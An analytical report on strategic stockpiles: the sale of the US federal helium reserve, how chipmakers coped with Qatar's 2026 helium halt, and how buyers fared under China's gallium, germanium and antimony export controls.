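Bo Sears, who runs the exploration company Helix, told Marketplace that federal helium was so cheap that private companies had no incentive to look for more, and that shortages followed. His company gains from higher prices, but others agreed with him. NPR's *The Weird Story Of Why Helium Prices Are Going Through The Roof* reported that producers were wary of expanding while the government was selling, and the American Association of Petroleum Geologists takes the same view in *The Untidy History of Federal Involvement in Helium*. None of these sources measured the effect, and the National Research Council described it only as a risk.

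The federal price formula probably held back small American fields from around 2007 until Congress replaced it in 2013. Refined helium more than tripled in price between 2000 and 2012, but many American producers sold crude helium to refiners, who paid at most about 10% more than the federal rate. Gas exporters in Qatar and Algeria refined their own helium, could sell it at the higher price, and built new plants. Before 2007 the formula had raised private prices, which if anything would have encouraged production.

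The sale explains less about the shortages of 2006 and 2007. The National Research Council traced those to breakdowns at American and Russian plants, a slow start at new plants in Algeria and Qatar, and a planned shutdown of the unit that prepares the reserve's helium for refining. In an informal poll of about 40 research programmes, almost half said they had lost supplies of liquid helium, some for weeks at a time.

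Throughout this period, the dome held at least 18 billion cubic feet of helium, nearly three years of world sales. The system allowed sales of only 2.1 billion cubic feet a year, and refiners did not buy even that much in 2006. Large federal users and their contractors had priority in a shortage, but most university laboratories and private chipmakers did not. The government ran the reserve as an ordinary supplier and had no rule for releasing helium to industry in an emergency.

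### The 2013 law

A flaw in the 1996 Act was that it abolished the fund that paid the reserve's running costs as soon as the reserve's debt was repaid. As sales improved, the debt fell to $44 million by late 2012, and a reserve that supplied roughly 30% of the world's helium was about to close.

Congress passed the Helium Stewardship Act in October 2013 to keep the reserve open. The law replaced the pricing formula with auctions and required refiners to offer spare capacity to other buyers at reasonable rates. It also told the Bureau of Land Management to sell helium as fast as the field could produce it until 3 billion cubic feet remained, keep that for federal users, and then dispose of everything by September 2021.

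In the first auction, in 2014, two refiners bought all 93 million cubic feet at an average of $161 per thousand cubic feet, according to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2015). Although the lot was small, the price was about double the earlier one, which supports the complaint that the formula had undervalued the gas. The refiners' purchase of the whole lot also suggests that the rule on sharing refineries did little at first to help outsiders compete.

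Massol and Rifaat tested the quick sell-off in a model of the world market, in which the reserve and the private producers each choose their sales to maximise profit over time. In the model, a slower sale would have raised the present value of the government's net revenue by 25.5% to 61%, depending on the scenario, and reduced the amount of helium that gas producers let escape.

### The sale of 2024

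The government missed the 2021 deadline, and officials opened sealed bids only in January 2024. Messer, which had run the system under contract for nearly two years, won with two bids totalling $423.35 million, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM accepts bids for the sale of Federal Helium System*. The deal closed on 27 June, after a period allowed for antitrust review.

Messer paid $70 million for a billion cubic feet of crude helium. A second lot, priced at $353 million, included another 800 million cubic feet and the system itself, with 23 gas wells, gas rights on 38,314 acres and 423 miles of pipeline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Interior Closes on Federal Helium System Sale to Gas Supplier* (2024). The first lot sold for $70 per thousand cubic feet, less than half the 2014 auction price. Helium in the dome is worth less to a buyer who must wait years to extract it, and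 few companies could use it without the wells and the pipeline.

Gas suppliers, hospitals, laboratories and chipmakers worried more about a supply interruption than about losing the stockpile. Rich Gottwald of the Compressed Gas Association, a trade group, told Marketplace that the pipeline crosses three states whose regulations had not applied to the federal government. He said a private owner might need up to 18 months to comply, and a shutdown for that long would cut off 20% of American supply. He wanted the government to settle the legal questions and hold another auction a few years later.

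A long shutdown does not seem to have happened. American output has stayed at about 80 million cubic metres a year since 2021, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, and was 81 million in 2025. A 20% loss would be clear in those figures.

### Did the sale remove a safeguard?

In October 2013 the dome still held about 10.8 billion cubic feet (306 million cubic metres) of helium, almost five times Qatar's 2025 output of about 63 million cubic metres. The wells could not have fully replaced that output, because they could deliver at most 2.1 billion cubic feet (59 million cubic metres) a year, and less as the field emptied. The government would also have had to keep refineries and liquefiers idle in normal years for use in an emergency. Even half the maximum flow would have helped a great deal in 2026, mostly in Asia,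 if the United States had allowed the helium to be exported.

The National Research Council suggested keeping part of the helium as a strategic reserve for critical users during long shortages. Its committee did not call the 1996 decision wrong, but Moses Chan, a physicist on the committee, told Feder in *Government handling of helium gets report card* that the members' consensus was that selling the reserve was unwise.

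By 2024 the reserve held too little helium to offer much protection against a shortage. The 1.8 billion cubic feet (about 51 million cubic metres) sold to Messer was roughly 5% of the reserve's peak. That helium stayed in Texas, where Messer can still sell it. The government gave up the right to decide when to release it and who gets it, which would have been useful in 2026, but most of the stockpile had already been sold under the laws of 1996 and 2013.

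Federal ownership may also have discouraged private storage. From 1975, the Bureau let companies on its pipeline store their own helium in the dome at cost, which gave them little reason to dig a cavern. Caliche opened its newest Texas cavern a year after the sale, which fits this explanation, but the simpler explanation could also be that repeated shortages had made storage profitable.

The government could have fixed its bad pricing and still held a stock, since a reserve that sold only in emergencies would not have held down crude helium prices year after year. But according to Massol and Rifaat's review, economists in the 1980s found little reason for the government to store helium at all. One of those studies, by Robert Pindyck, assumed a competitive market and firms that are indifferent to risk, though a handful of companies control helium supply. Massol and Rifaat's model accounts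 for this concentration, but it contains no random shocks, so it can't be used to value a reserve as insurance against a war in the Gulf.

### The October 2026 listing

On 23 October 2026 the Energy Department designated helium a critical material under the Energy Act of 2020. The Act covers non-fuel materials that serve an essential function in energy technology and face a high risk of supply disruption. The department had left helium off its 2023 list because the gas is used to make chips but does not end up in them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Energy Department Finalizes Critical Materials List*. In its new notice, the department calls helium "non-substitutable" in semiconductor manufacturing, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material following 60 Minutes report*.

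The listing makes more federal financing available to helium producers and commits the government to closer monitoring. The department used its 2023 list to set research priorities and decide which projects could apply for a tax credit. This time it concluded that American extraction plants are running at their limits and that new ones take years to permit and build, so any money will probably go to production. The department announced no spending, purchases or stockpile in the notice, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The listing also does not bring helium into Project Vault, which buys from a separate Interior Department list. Helium was on that list in 2018, but the US Geological Survey later dropped it because domestic supply looked secure.

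There is no known agency proposal for a new helium reserve, or bill devoted to one. The closest is a bipartisan bill from January 2026, sponsored in the Senate by Jeanne Shaheen and Todd Young, for a $2.5 billion Strategic Resilience Reserve. A seven-member board would buy minerals that federal agencies consider critical and could sell them to private industry as well as for defence, according to Newsmax's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create $2.5B Critical Minerals Stockpile* (2026). The October listing might strengthen a case for including helium, but the minerals would be stored in warehouses, which do not suit helium. The government would have to rent underground space from Messer or in one of the Texas salt caverns, and buying helium now would leave less for hospitals and fabs during the shortage.

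## Did stocks protect chipmakers when Qatar's helium stopped in 2026?

Chipmakers kept their factories running after Qatar stopped producing helium in March 2026, and no government released any helium to help them. The United States had sold its reserve, China was only starting to build one, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had no state stock. Company inventories kept the large factories supplied for the first months. After that, the factories used helium from other countries, mainly the United States, while laboratories and smaller buyers went short.

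### From the strikes to China's export ban

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, and struck Ras Laffan, the industrial city north of Doha where Qatar liquefies natural gas and extracts helium. The state company QatarEnergy stopped production there on 2 March, according to two Tom's Hardware articles, and declared force majeure, which frees a seller from its contracts when something like a war prevents delivery. The earlier article, *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, dates the declaration to 4 March, while the later one dates it to 2 March. All three of Qatar's helium plants shut, which cut world supply by about 30%, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026).

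The blockade has probably kept more helium off the market than the bombing has. In March QatarEnergy announced that the damage would cut its helium exports by 14% a year. That is about 9 million cubic metres, or under 5% of world output. Its chief executive expected repairs to the gas plants to take three to five years, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies*. Qatar could probably produce most of the remaining 86% if ships could collect it. In October the consultant Phil Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would likely end "tomorrow" if the strait opened.

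He was probably too optimistic about the speed. Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation, a Canadian research body, said in *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) that Qatar was unlikely to restart fully until it trusted the strait to be safe. In late June, American and Iranian officials were negotiating peace terms and Qatar was sending empty gas tankers back through the strait, but by 10 July fighting had resumed. The 14% figure predates this second round of fighting.

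Russia, the third-largest producer, responded by imposing temporary export controls in April to protect its domestic supply, according to Boston 25 News's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*. Krugel adds that Russia wanted the gas for its military and that Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy plants reduced supply further.

China banned helium exports on 10 July, with immediate effect. It imports 85% or more of its helium, and Qatar has supplied over half of those imports in recent years, according to Reuters' *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (2026). The ban therefore affected little helium produced in China. It mostly stopped Chinese companies from reselling imported Russian helium to Europe and elsewhere.

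China's helium export ban works differently from its controls on gallium, under which officials decide on each sale. *China temporarily bans helium exports with immediate effect* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the notice named no destinations, exemptions or licensing arrangements. Beijing therefore can't use the ban to favour one customer over another. On 16 July, the commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said that China had acted to ensure domestic supply and had followed World Trade Organization rules (*China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes*, Xinhua, 2026). Those rules let a member ban exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage. His account is believable because Beijing had already restricted exports of fuel, fertiliser and sulphuric acid to protect domestic supply.

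The ban still appears to be in force in early December. Xinhua's *China imposes temporary export ban on helium* (2026) reports that the ban has no expiry date and that the ministry promised to announce any adjustment separately. No such announcement is known. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of another ban, on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the minerals listed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) do not include helium.

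Beijing may need the export ban less than it did in July. At the end of August, Chinese-made helium delivered by tube trailer cost 91–100 yuan a cubic metre and imported helium cost 118–125 yuan (中金在线, *氦气：动能不足，价格弱势下挫*, 2026). By the end of November, both prices had fallen by about a quarter, to 70–76 yuan and 90–95 yuan (中金在线, *氦气：氛围向好，价格小幅上行*, 2026), although the domestic price had risen by 10 yuan since the middle of the month. An export ban lowers prices at home by trapping gas there, so cheaper helium in China doesn't mean the shortage has eased elsewhere.

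Qatar's plants are unlikely to recover soon. *Frozen Out* (4 December 2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, quotes the International Energy Agency as expecting Qatar's gas exports to remain constrained after the missile strikes. That will limit its helium supply too.

### From Qatari to American helium

Taiwan depended on Qatar even more than South Korea, whose dependence was 64.7%. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Unlike South Korea's figure, Taiwan's is for a customs category that also includes neon, krypton and xenon. Helium probably makes up most of the category, so Taiwan's dependence for helium alone was probably similar.

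Both countries had a warning in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to shortages of helium and neon. South Korea responded by looking for other suppliers and trying to produce the gases itself. Three years later it still bought two-thirds of its helium from one country, and Taiwan's dependence had nearly doubled since 2021. Qatar was a large and reliable seller until the 2026 war, so buyers had little commercial reason to pay more to diversify their suppliers.

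Taiwan's importers switched suppliers quickly once they had to. The American share of Taiwan's rare gas imports rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *美將氦氣列關鍵原料清單 聲明無可行的替代品*. That average includes January and February, before the war. If the American share was still 4% in those two months and Taiwan imported the same amount every month, the share from March to June would have averaged about 88%, as high as Qatar's the year before. If the customs figures are in dollars, the shift in volume was smaller, because higher prices after March gave the later months more weight.

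By mid-July the United States was also the largest helium source for South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's (2026) analysis of customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* cites Census Bureau data showing that American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began. Some of that increase may come from higher prices rather than larger volumes.

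American extraction plants were already running at their limits, so most of the additional gas must have come from elsewhere. Some came from storage. Air Products told Petroni and Orru (*Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*) that drawing on its salt cavern in Texas had let it keep serving customers when Qatari deliveries fell. Some was probably gas that customers in the United States would otherwise have received.

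### Why there was enough helium for fabs

Without Qatar's 63 million cubic metres, the world's helium output in 2025 would have been about 127 million. Chipmakers account for 10% to 15% of world demand according to Krugel, a fifth according to the Compressed Gas Association, and about a quarter according to Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the ratings firm Moody's. Even a quarter is only about 48 million cubic metres, so the other producers could have supplied every chip fab in the world more than twice over.

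The market also had some spare capacity before the war. Algerie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* puts production capacity at about 207 million cubic metres a year and demand at about 176 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, the world is short by some 32 million, or 18% of demand. That is about half the lost supply, which fits Kornbluth's estimate in April that other producers could eventually replace more than half of what was lost. The real gap may be larger, because some of the spare capacity was in Qatar and some is in Russia, which now limits exports.

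Some users therefore had to go without helium, and price and contracts determined which ones. Even tripling helium's price adds less than 2% to the cost of a processed wafer. Quinn-Barabanov argued that chipmakers' profit margins let them outbid nearly every other user. In March, Korean companies were already paying premiums to secure American helium, and a Korean government official told Reuters that "Price aside, securing the stock right now is the top priority", according to the Deccan Herald.

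Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics suggests that advanced chips need far more helium than these shares imply, but his figures can't be right. He told Business Today (*China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*) that fabs use about 240 litres of liquid helium per wafer at the 2-nanometre generation, up from 8 to 10 litres at 45 nanometres. An increase is plausible because newer chips go through more etching steps. But at 240 litres each, a million wafers, roughly a year's work for one very large fab, would use about 168 million cubic metres of helium gas, nearly 90% of the world's annual production. Helium would also be a large part of the cost of a wafer.

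Long contracts also helped, though less directly than chipmakers' statements suggest. Contracts don't increase the supply of helium, and QatarEnergy's declaration had just cancelled its obligations. But fabs mostly buy from gas companies such as Linde and Air Liquide, which have several sources, and a customer with a contract gets its share of whatever those companies can still find. Linde said it was focusing on its existing commitments. Petroni and Orru also cite new deals for Air Liquide to supply SK Hynix and Air Products to supply a Samsung site, but these cover industrial gases in general and are weak evidence about helium.

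Moving the gas was the hardest part. In early March Kornbluth said that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas companies might have to move their insulated containers to other countries and get new suppliers approved, which could take months. He expected supply to be tightest before the containers had left the Gulf and reached a plant that could fill them, so stocks mattered most in those first weeks.

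### Four to six months of stock, or 45 days?

Estimates of those stocks varied. In March an employee of one of Samsung's helium suppliers told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months of inventory. The Korean official said the country had enough to last through the first half of the year. But liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days, or 35 to 40 according to Algerie360. Hui said Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers tend to keep little in reserve.

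These statements conflict only if "inventory" means liquid helium in tanks at the fab. The supplier's employee may have meant how long the stock would last while other deliveries continued, since his company bought from the United States as well as Qatar. A stock of 45 days lasts much longer than that if most deliveries still arrive:

| Share of normal supply still arriving | Cover from a 45-day stock |
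|---|---|
| None | 1.5 months |
| 35%, as if South Korea lost all its Qatari helium and replaced none | 2.3 months |
| 63% | 4 months |
| 75% | 6 months |
| 100% | No limit |

For a 45-day stock to last four to six months, Korean chipmakers would have had to replace 42% to 62% of their Qatari helium. That is close to the share Kornbluth thought the world market could replace. But American helium is already a few weeks old when it reaches Korea, so the usable stock is less than 45 days. If the usable stock were 30 days, chipmakers would have had to replace 62% to 74%.

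The employee may instead have counted helium that gas companies were storing in caverns for the two chipmakers or had already promised to ship. This is also possible, since Quinn-Barabanov says existing caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Either way, much of the four-to-six-month supply was outside the fabs and had to cross an ocean before the chipmakers could use it.

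Stocks alone couldn't have lasted until the autumn, since a six-month supply would have run out in early September if fabs had drawn on it from 2 March. In November there were still no reports of a large fab closing, and by then the fabs had been relying on new deliveries for months. The stocks gave them time to arrange those deliveries, which is the delay that theorists expect from a reserve. This worked because other countries had helium to sell.

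### Who went short

Gas companies began rationing within weeks. Cliff Cain, who runs the exploration company Pulsar Helium, said that by April some customers were being told to expect half their normal supply. Kornbluth expected medical users and chipmakers to get priority.

University laboratories were further back in the queue for helium. Joe Sachleben runs a laboratory at the University of Chicago whose magnets, used in research on breast cancer drugs and Alzheimer's disease, need about 100 litres of liquid helium every couple of months. His supplier cut him to 50% of what he had used the year before. He found a second supplier, but it would not guarantee deliveries and told him in September that it was about to run out. He told CBS that the laboratory had to decide "which machines are we going to sacrifice". Even a short interruption in supply may do lasting damage, because a magnet that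 runs out of helium can be ruined.

Hospitals seem to have done better than laboratories. Some hospitals worried about supply in March, but there is less evidence that scans were cancelled. Suppliers gave medical users priority, and many newer MRI scanners lose very little helium.

Small chipmakers fell somewhere in between. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota makes chips for cars, data-centre servers and the US military, and uses helium in 40% to 50% of its fab's machines. It buys from three suppliers, one of which limited its deliveries. Polar still planned to double its output, to about 140 million chips a month. Its experience suggests that buying from several suppliers can protect a company with little buying power, at least when only one of them cuts deliveries.

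Companies that make parts for chip equipment felt the shortage early. Jerry Zhang, head of Chinese sales at the Swiss company VAT, said at a Shanghai trade fair that it was already affecting production at his company and others, according to Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). Such companies use helium to test vacuum parts for leaks. Another executive at the fair described delays in raw materials from Israel rather than helium.

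Spot prices, which buyers without a contract pay, were up 40% to 100% by late March and had tripled by October, according to the former Air Liquide executive Richard Brook. Most large users buy on long contracts and paid less. The increase hurt laboratories far more than fabs, because liquid helium is one of the main costs of running laboratory magnets.

A public reserve might have made the most difference to laboratories and small manufacturers, because a government that owned helium could have sold them some at a price they could afford. The large fabs didn't need one, since they could outbid everyone else. Private stocks went to the customers with the best contracts and the most money, which kept AI chips in production but delayed research.

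### Did the calm last?

The most confident accounts date from June, when Qatar was preparing to resume shipments. On 25 June Petroni and Orru reported that the chip industry "didn't even blink". Taiwan's TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics said their production was unaffected. Two weeks after that report, China banned exports and the prospect of an early recovery had gone.

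Later evidence is thinner. On 31 July, Wang (2026) reported in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. In early November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had heard of no company shutting a plant. Hayes uses helium but is not a chip executive, and the industry's trade association had not answered Marketplace's questions by its deadline. Chipmakers also have reason to play down a shortage, since admitting one would worry customers and investors, but a long stoppage at TSMC or Samsung would be very hard to hide.

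The amount of helium left in storage is a bigger worry than any of these statements. The market is losing more than 5 million cubic metres of Qatari helium every month, for a total of about 47 million by early December, before counting what other producers have added. Linde's Texas cavern could hold that much, but the company has not said how full it was. In October some suppliers were still drawing on their caverns. If those run low while the strait is closed, gas companies will have to cut deliveries further, and the cuts may reach customers who have so far been spared.

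Chipmakers were well prepared, but they were also lucky that the helium market had been in surplus since early 2024, which made the shock milder than the loss of 30% of supply suggests. If the war had come during one of the four earlier helium shortages, when there was little spare production, the shortfall would have been much larger and the same inventories would have run out.

### Does American helium give Washington leverage?

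With Qatar out of the market, the United States produces about 64% of the remaining helium supply, up from 43% before the war. Taiwan and South Korea have replaced one dominant supplier with another, as Wang warned. The United States is an ally, but it also wants things from them, including investment and cooperation on export controls.

Even so, an American threat to cut off their helium would be hard to believe. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI processors, and Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, so a helium embargo on any of them would soon stop the supply of AI hardware to American companies. China would lose little more than sales revenue by withholding gallium. The United States would also lose little revenue by withholding helium, but it would be cutting off its own chips. Quinn-Barabanov expects the helium to keep flowing partly because the United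 States needs those chips, and Washington is not known to have used helium to gain leverage in 2026.

Washington would more likely want to pressure China, which buys little American helium. Analysts quoted in 东方财富网's *事关氦气，业内最新研判* (2026) judged that the American decision in October to list helium as a critical material would have a manageable effect on Chinese industry, because China has a range of suppliers and growing domestic output, some of which chipmakers already use. Chinese financial media have an incentive to reassure investors, but the fall in Chinese helium prices since August supports the analysts' view. Russia is also sending much of its helium to China. An American export control on helium would therefore raise China's costs only if it reduced global supply, and that would hurt Taiwan and South Korea more.

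Controlling helium containers might give Washington a little more power than controlling the gas. Algerie360 reports that American restrictions on exporting the highly insulated containers are making it harder for new producers to ship liquid helium. The restrictions could slow competitors to American suppliers, but they take effect slowly, and existing containers can stay in use for many years.

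A shortage at home is a more plausible reason for Washington to restrict exports. Russia and China both limited theirs to protect domestic users. American laboratories and at least one American chipmaker are on rations while exports have risen sharply. Defence contractors, whom the Pentagon has asked to make more missiles, also need helium. A president facing complaints from hospitals and weapons makers could order gas companies to serve American customers first. Asian chipmakers would then need to find a second replacement supplier. Algeria's helium plants could produce 50 million cubic metres a year but made only 11 million in 2025, because its gas liquefaction plants run at less than 40% of capacity. Russia, the next largest seller, has its own export controls.

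## Did stocks protect buyers from China's controls on gallium and germanium?

China's controls on gallium tested buyers' stocks harder than Qatar's halt in helium production, because chipmakers could turn to American helium but gallium has no second large producer. Gallium buyers still did better than germanium buyers. American companies used about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, although China banned sales to the United States until November. They ended the year with as much in store as they had at the start, so their own stocks supplied little of what they used. Most of the metal came through other countries, from foreign stocks, recycled scrap and Chinese gallium that evaded the ban.

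### What China controls and what it has suspended

China announced its first controls, on gallium and germanium, in July 2023, after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted its access to chipmaking tools. From 1 August exporters needed a licence to ship either metal and had to tell the commerce ministry who would use it. On 15 September 2024 China extended licensing to six antimony products, including ore, metal and oxide, according to *China's Antimony Export Restrictions* by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

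China's Ministry of Commerce went further on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Its *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. It also bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle" and orders stricter checks on graphite. Anyone in any country who passes Chinese-made items to an American buyer in breach of the notice is liable under Chinese law.

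As part of the trade truce, the ministry suspended the second clause for a year in its *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025). On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. The suspension now ends close to 10 January, when other parts of the truce expire, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. The first clause remains in force, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times confirmed.

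| Chinese rule | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 1 August 2023 | In force |
| Licences for antimony | 15 September 2024 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use items for US military users or uses | 3 December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | 3 December 2024 | Suspended from 9 November 2025 to 27 January 2027 |
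| Controls on gallium extraction technology | 2 January 2025 | No known suspension |

The suspension lets civilian American buyers apply for export licences again, as buyers elsewhere do, but it does not help military buyers such as radar makers. It may not fully reassure civilian suppliers either, because a refiner in Japan or Germany can sell to both civilian and military customers and may not know where its metal ends up. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* reports that more than 11,000 parts used by the Pentagon need gallium, and that nearly 85% of the defence supply chains containing it include at least one Chinese supplier.

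Licensing also hinders stockpiling because each export must have a committed end user, and a trader buying metal to hold for future customers has none to name. This requirement made it hard to rebuild stocks outside China, according to the USGS's 2025 gallium chapter.

### What happened to exports and prices

China's germanium metal exports for January to September fell from 36.7 tonnes in 2023 to 18.8 tonnes in 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025, according to the *Germanium* chapter of the USGS review (Tolcin, 2026). Buyers who rushed to order before the controls probably inflated the 2023 figure, but a fall of four-fifths is far too large for that to explain. *China's Mineral Export Restrictions* (Swedish Institute of International Affairs, 2025) reports that exports of unwrought gallium were near zero throughout 2025, and that the United States and the Netherlands faced complete bans in practice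 before China announced any official ban.

Gallium now costs far more outside China than inside it. In China a kilogram cost $240 in June 2023, $420 in October 2024 and about $247 by late summer 2026. In Rotterdam the price rose 43% within a month of the first announcement of controls and was $687 in May 2025. By March 2026 it had reached about $2,100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double*. In June a seller got $2,925 for gallium bound for Japan's electronics and chip industry, the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported.

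The price of gallium outside China roughly tripled between May 2025, when China's ban on exports to the United States was in force, and March 2026, four months after China suspended the ban. Licensing seems to be restricting supply more than the ban did. Tom's Hardware also blames the war in the Gulf, which closed aluminium smelters, but that can't explain much, because producers recover gallium before smelting, at alumina refineries.

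A better explanation is that buyers were competing to build stocks. Makers of gallium chips told DIGITIMES that they had given up just-in-time purchasing and would accept a loss later if prices fell. Defence contractors fear that Project Vault will have the same effect, though in this case companies' own buying caused it.

Unlike gallium, germanium has risen in price inside China as well as in Europe. The European price went from $3,150 a kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 that October. In China, germanium ingot cost 27,250 yuan a kilogram (roughly $4,000) in October 2026, up almost 15% since early August, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Supply-demand pattern unchanged, germanium prices continue to consolidate on a strong note*, which attributes the rise to scarce ore and low stocks at smelters. China has a glut of gallium and a shortage of germanium, so a stock of germanium would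 probably lose much less of its value than a stock of gallium if Beijing dropped its controls.

### How metal still reached American buyers

The figures below, in tonnes, come from the USGS and include its estimates for 2025.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Gallium use | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Gallium users' stocks at year-end | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
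| Germanium metal imports | 14 | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Germanium dioxide imports, germanium content | 15 | 14 | 11 | 17 |

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled to 25 tonnes in the year of the ban. China's recorded exports were close to nothing, and producers elsewhere made only nine tonnes of new metal. Most of the imports must therefore have come from stocks or scrap in third countries, or from Chinese gallium that left the country as something else.

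Some Chinese gallium still reached American buyers despite China's export ban. Levi Parker, who runs the American firm Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kilograms a month from China (*How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban*, 2025). Agents bought it from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. He wanted 500 kilograms a month but thought bigger shipments would attract attention. His purchases come to 2.4 tonnes a year, about a tenth of American imports. American law does not forbid them.

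Before the ban, traders had little need to hide rerouted shipments. A consultant at the research firm CRU told S&P Global (2025) that China used to be quite tolerant of re-exports. That changed in May 2025, when more than ten ministries, including the one that runs China's intelligence service, began a joint campaign against smuggling. Serious cases can bring more than five years in prison.

The evidence that Chinese material reached the United States through other countries is best for antimony. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. Mexico's reopened only in April 2025. One Thai company, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony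 products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The shipping records don't prove where the raw material came from, but it is hard to think of a source other than China that is large enough.

Germanium was harder to reroute. American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, although Reuters had calculated in July that imports of all three metals were on course to match or exceed their level before the ban. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, which Tolcin attributes to buyers hurrying to beat possible tariffs on Canadian goods. Net imports of the two forms together were about 17 tonnes in 2025, down from 23 in 2024. Makers of infrared lenses, who need the metal, had the most trouble.

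The gallium figures also make American supply look better than it was. American firms import gallium in gallium arsenide wafers too, and wafer imports fell from 152 to 110 tonnes. Gallium makes up nearly half the weight of gallium arsenide, so the wafers brought in about 20 tonnes less gallium, more than offsetting the 14 extra tonnes of metal.

### What was in the warehouses

In July 2023, days after China's first announcement, a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the department had a strategic stock of germanium but none of gallium (Ali and Stewart, 2023). The department then did little to change this. The official stockpile plan for fiscal year 2025, most of which fell within China's ban, allowed sales of up to five tonnes of germanium but no purchases, and CSIS found that gallium was not on the purchasing list.

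American gallium users added about half a tonne to their stocks in 2023, raising them from seven weeks of use to about ten, and have added almost nothing since. In a full cutoff, a dealer smuggling in 200 kilograms a month would make those stocks last nine days longer. The country's total stocks would probably last longer than ten weeks, because in 2025 it imported six tonnes more gallium metal than its factories used, and traders or refiners outside the USGS survey may hold some of it. If they held all six tonnes, the total would last closer to six months.

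There are signs that buyers are hoarding germanium, but no figures for the total amount. Jessica DeGroote Nelson of the American lens maker Edmund Optics said some customers now buy germanium before they have finished designing the product it is for, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026). The Defense Logistics Agency has set aside about 126 surplus thermal cameras and gunsights for their germanium, but these can't replace tonnes of lost imports.

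CSIS proposed in 2025 that the Pentagon buy at least 50 tonnes of gallium over five years. No such purchase is known. The metal would have cost $29 million at that year's average import price, and would cost $105 million at $2,100 a kilogram. CSIS also gives gallium a shelf life of one year, but that is probably how long suppliers guarantee the purity of packaged metal, and a refiner can restore that purity.

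### What a full cutoff would cost

The USGS estimated the damage before China imposed its ban, in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024). The model first works out how much metal would be left for the rest of the world. Let *s* be the share of supply outside China that disappears, after companies and governments have released their inventories, and *R* the new price divided by the old one. For gallium,

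*s* = *R*^0.40 − *R*^(−0.53)

The exponents are elasticities, so a 1% rise in price raises supply by 0.40% and cuts demand by 0.53%. In this equation, if China stopped all its net exports, which were 159 tonnes in 2022, the price would rise to about 2.6 times its old level and use outside China would fall by 39.5%.

The second step applies that shortage to a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another. The model calculates the pattern of production closest to the old one that needs no more gallium than is available. It assumes that an industry needs gallium only for the products that contain it, so a shortage does not shut down makers of ordinary silicon chips.

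| Metal China withholds for a year | Loss of US GDP, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The gallium loss is about 0.013% of American GDP, and nearly half of it falls on the chip industry. Higher prices cause only 6% of the loss, and the rest comes from production that stops for lack of gallium. CSIS cites the study's $8 billion loss figure without mentioning that it is the top of the range.

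The strongest case for stocks in this episode is the model's estimate that germanium inventories outside China could make up for the loss of as much as 58% of China's net exports for a year, with no effect on the price. The model predicts that the price would rise 26% if China sold none at all, but the average European price nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 while China was still selling some. The model covers a single year, and inventories can be released only once.

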